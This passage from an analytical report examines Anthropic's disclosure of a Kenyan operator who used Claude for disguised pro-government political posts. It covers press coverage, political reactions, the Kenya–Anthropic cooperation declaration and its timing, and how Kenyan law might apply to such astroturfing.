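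The Standard also published Odongo's broader article, *Propaganda machine*. Its summary called AI-generated propaganda "a major threat" to the 2027 election and listed bots, deepfakes and coordinated campaigns. The Kenyan Claude case is weak evidence of a major threat, since Anthropic gave it the lowest rating for spread, but it is better evidence that such campaigns are easy to start.

In their first reports, Capital FM and TechMoran quoted no Kenyan politicians, officials or campaigners and did not mention asking Wandayi for comment. They also did not report looking for the posts or for the marketer behind the name "Elkins Marketer". Kenyan reporters were better placed than Anthropic to look for both, because they could have recognised local influencers and called the people involved.

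### Politicians and officials

Neither Wandayi nor Gachagua appears to have responded publicly to Anthropic's findings.

The opposition was already complaining about AI propaganda in early 2025. On 26 February, Eugene Wamalwa, a party leader in the opposition alliance, accused the government of using AI to discredit it, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Eugene Wamalwa Claims Govt is Using AI to Target Opposition*. He said someone had generated fake letters and photographs suggesting that Kalonzo Musyoka was about to join the government.

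Wamalwa described an aim similar to that of the 2026 posts, which was to make the opposition look as if it were falling apart. One difference is that Musyoka could deny writing a letter or being in a photograph. Wamalwa also made his accusation more than a year before the tariff posts, and Anthropic's findings do not confirm it, because they did not establish that the government was involved or that the operation was linked to earlier forgeries.

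In February 2025 Korir Sing'Oei, the top civil servant in Kenya's foreign ministry, posted a fake CNN broadcast on his official X account, as Muriuki (2025) reported in *Shock, disbelief after Foreign Affairs PS shares CNN deepfake video*. In the video, an AI-generated version of the presenter Fareed Zakaria discussed Kenya's peace efforts in Sudan. Sing'Oei may not have known the video was fake, but his post shows how AI-made praise for the government could reach a large audience without a network of fake accounts.

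A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, spoke publicly about AI safety. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported on 17 September that Kenya was working on an international declaration with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom. The focus was on protecting children, and the article did not mention the Claude case or elections.

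### The agreement with Anthropic

Thigo had been in talks with Anthropic before the company published its findings. *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (Lusige, 2026) reported on 24 July that Thigo had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Silicon Valley. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads the company's work on socially beneficial uses of AI, also took part. They discussed health care, education, training for public servants and executives, and research on African priorities. Thigo said he wanted a partnership built on "co creation, trust, safety by design" and local skills.

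The two sides signed a Joint Declaration in New York on 22 September, during the United Nations General Assembly. Sing'Oei signed for Kenya and Kelly for Anthropic. Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) gave its main terms:

- The cooperation covers AI skills, research, responsible use in government, AI safety and evaluation, and applications in education and health.
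- Individual ministries, departments and agencies can develop their own programmes with Anthropic under the declaration.
- Kenyan law governs any use of data in those programmes, including the country's rules on data protection and cybersecurity.
- The declaration leaves Kenya's authority over its public data unchanged.
- The Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry guide the cooperation.

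Capital FM's list of fields does not include elections. "AI safety and evaluation" could cover them, for example if Kenyan researchers tested how Claude responds to requests for disguised political posts in English, Swahili and Sheng. *Kenya Signs AI Cooperation Deal with Anthropic* (Bwire, 2026) reported that the partners would assess the safety and performance of advanced AI systems, but described no such test.

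Such a test would raise a question of independence, because the two offices guiding the cooperation belong to the government that the operator's posts favoured. Opposition parties might reasonably want the electoral commission or a university to run any work on election propaganda. The declaration may allow this, since it leaves the details to later programmes.

### The timing

The signing came 12 days after Anthropic's disclosure, and some outlets connected the two events. Whitehead (2026) noted in the full headline of *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that Kenya had been "named in the company's threat report" days earlier. That wording could suggest that Anthropic had accused the Kenyan state, but the company had described an operator in Kenya and found no government involvement. Bwire mentioned the Claude operation in his article on the agreement but did not suggest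 that it had led to the signing.

The July meeting makes it unlikely that the disclosure prompted the partnership. Governments also often sign agreements when their officials gather for the General Assembly, which would explain the date of the signing. Kenya had just made another AI agreement, a five-year one with a group at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, which Whitehead (2026) covered in *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution* on 21 September.

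The overlap still gave Anthropic a possible conflict of interest. It may have been investigating a pro-government campaign over the summer while discussing a partnership with the same government, which would have given it a reason to avoid accusing its prospective partner. Anthropic did not mention the talks in its case study, and disclosing them would have helped readers judge its finding of no government involvement.

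There is no evidence that the talks affected the investigation. Anthropic published the case before the signing, and its account could have embarrassed the Kenyan government: it named the minister whom the posts praised and judged the operation "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition". It is not known whether Anthropic told Kenyan officials about the case in advance. Anthropic wrote that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" across the operations in its report, but did not say whether it had done so in Kenya.

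Anthropic (2026) had announced a similar agreement with Rwanda in February. The three-year memorandum covers health, education and the public sector, and was Anthropic's first with an African government to cover several sectors. In *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?*, Harris (2026) reported experts' warnings about data risks and dependence on one foreign supplier.

Both concerns could apply to Kenya. The declaration's data terms partly address the first, but requiring Anthropic to follow Kenyan law would not make it easier for a ministry to switch suppliers after training its staff on Claude. Dependence could also matter for elections, because a government that relies on an AI company may be slower to criticise how the company handles political misuse.

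### What Kenyan law covers

The operator's reported claims were either mostly true or partly predictions, so they would be hard to prosecute as false. The operator's clearest deception was making the posts seem to come from unconnected citizens.

The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 created two offences that might apply. One is intentionally publishing "false, misleading or fictitious" data with the intent that others treat it as authentic. A prosecutor could argue that an invented citizen is fictitious data, even if everything that citizen says about electricity prices is true. The other is knowingly publishing false information that causes panic or violence, or is likely to damage someone's reputation. This might cover a false allegation against Gachagua or Kenyatta, but Anthropic did not say whether the posts contained any.

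The Bloggers Association of Kenya challenged these offences in court, arguing that they are vague and threaten free expression, so whether prosecutors can use them depends on the outcome. Amendments that Ruto signed in October 2025 dealt with other matters, including online harassment and website blocking. A High Court judge temporarily suspended part of the new harassment provision within days.

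The table applies the main laws, as Parliament passed them, to posts like the operator's.

| Law | False statements | Secretly paid or AI-written opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act 2018, offence of false publication | Covered if the publisher acts intentionally and wants people to treat them as authentic | Arguably covered if the supposed speaker is invented; payment and AI use are not offences in themselves |
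| The same Act, offence of publishing false information | Covered if knowingly false and linked to panic, violence or damage to a reputation | Not covered unless the post also contains a false statement |
| Data Protection Act 2019 | Relevant only if the publisher misuses a real person's data | Relevant only if, for example, a fake account uses a real person's name and photograph |
| Election Offences Act 2016, limits on public resources | Not the test | Relevant if someone uses public money or staff for campaigning |

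A privately funded campaign using invented people would fall outside both the limits on public resources and the data protection law. Kenya also has an AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, which can lead to new rules but does not create offences. According to Bwire, it covers governance, skills, research and infrastructure.

Whichever law applied, police would first have to identify the operator, and would probably need account records from both Anthropic and X to do so.

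### Election preparations and free speech

The electoral commission has pursued at least one case of alleged online falsehood. In September, Capital FM reported in a headline that the commission was seeking arrests over a viral clip alleging electoral malpractice at Kenyatta University. The commission can investigate an allegation about a particular place, but it has no comparable way to check whether 50 people are really pleased with a minister.

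In October, opposition leaders Fred Matiang'i and Ndindi Nyoro, who leads the People's Party of Kenya, condemned a proposed change to election law, according to allAfrica's *Opposition Leaders Warn Elections Bill Could Undermine Transparency Ahead of 2027 Poll* (2026). They said it would remove the requirement for the electoral commission to livestream the announcement of results at polling stations. Livestreaming could help voters reject false claims about the count, though it would not address astroturfing during the campaign.

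Parliament could close the gap in the law by making it an offence to publish political posts under invented identities. The objection is that the same law would threaten people who criticise the government anonymously for fear of retaliation, a fear supported by Amnesty International's findings on attacks against young activists. Article 33 of Kenya's constitution protects freedom of expression, with exceptions for incitement to violence, hate speech and war propaganda. Praise for a minister from a fake account fits none of those exceptions, but Parliament can set other limits on the right if they are reasonable and justifiable.

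In 2016 Kenya's High Court struck down a vaguely worded provision that made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages electronically. Prosecutors had used it against Geoffrey Andare over a Facebook post.

A ban on AI-written political posts would be even harder to justify. Someone might use Claude to put a sincere opinion into better English, or to write satire that nobody mistakes for news. In his 2025 speech, Wamalwa mentioned young Kenyans putting politicians "in coffins", alluding to AI-made images that government critics had shared. A broad ban could cover those images as well as the forged letters he was complaining about.

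A narrower law could require anyone who pays for political posts to disclose the payment, and require the people they hire to label the posts. It would exempt unpaid anonymous critics and apply to true statements as well as false ones. It would cover the Kenyan operator if a client had paid for the work, but not if the operator was a volunteer or was writing samples to attract clients.
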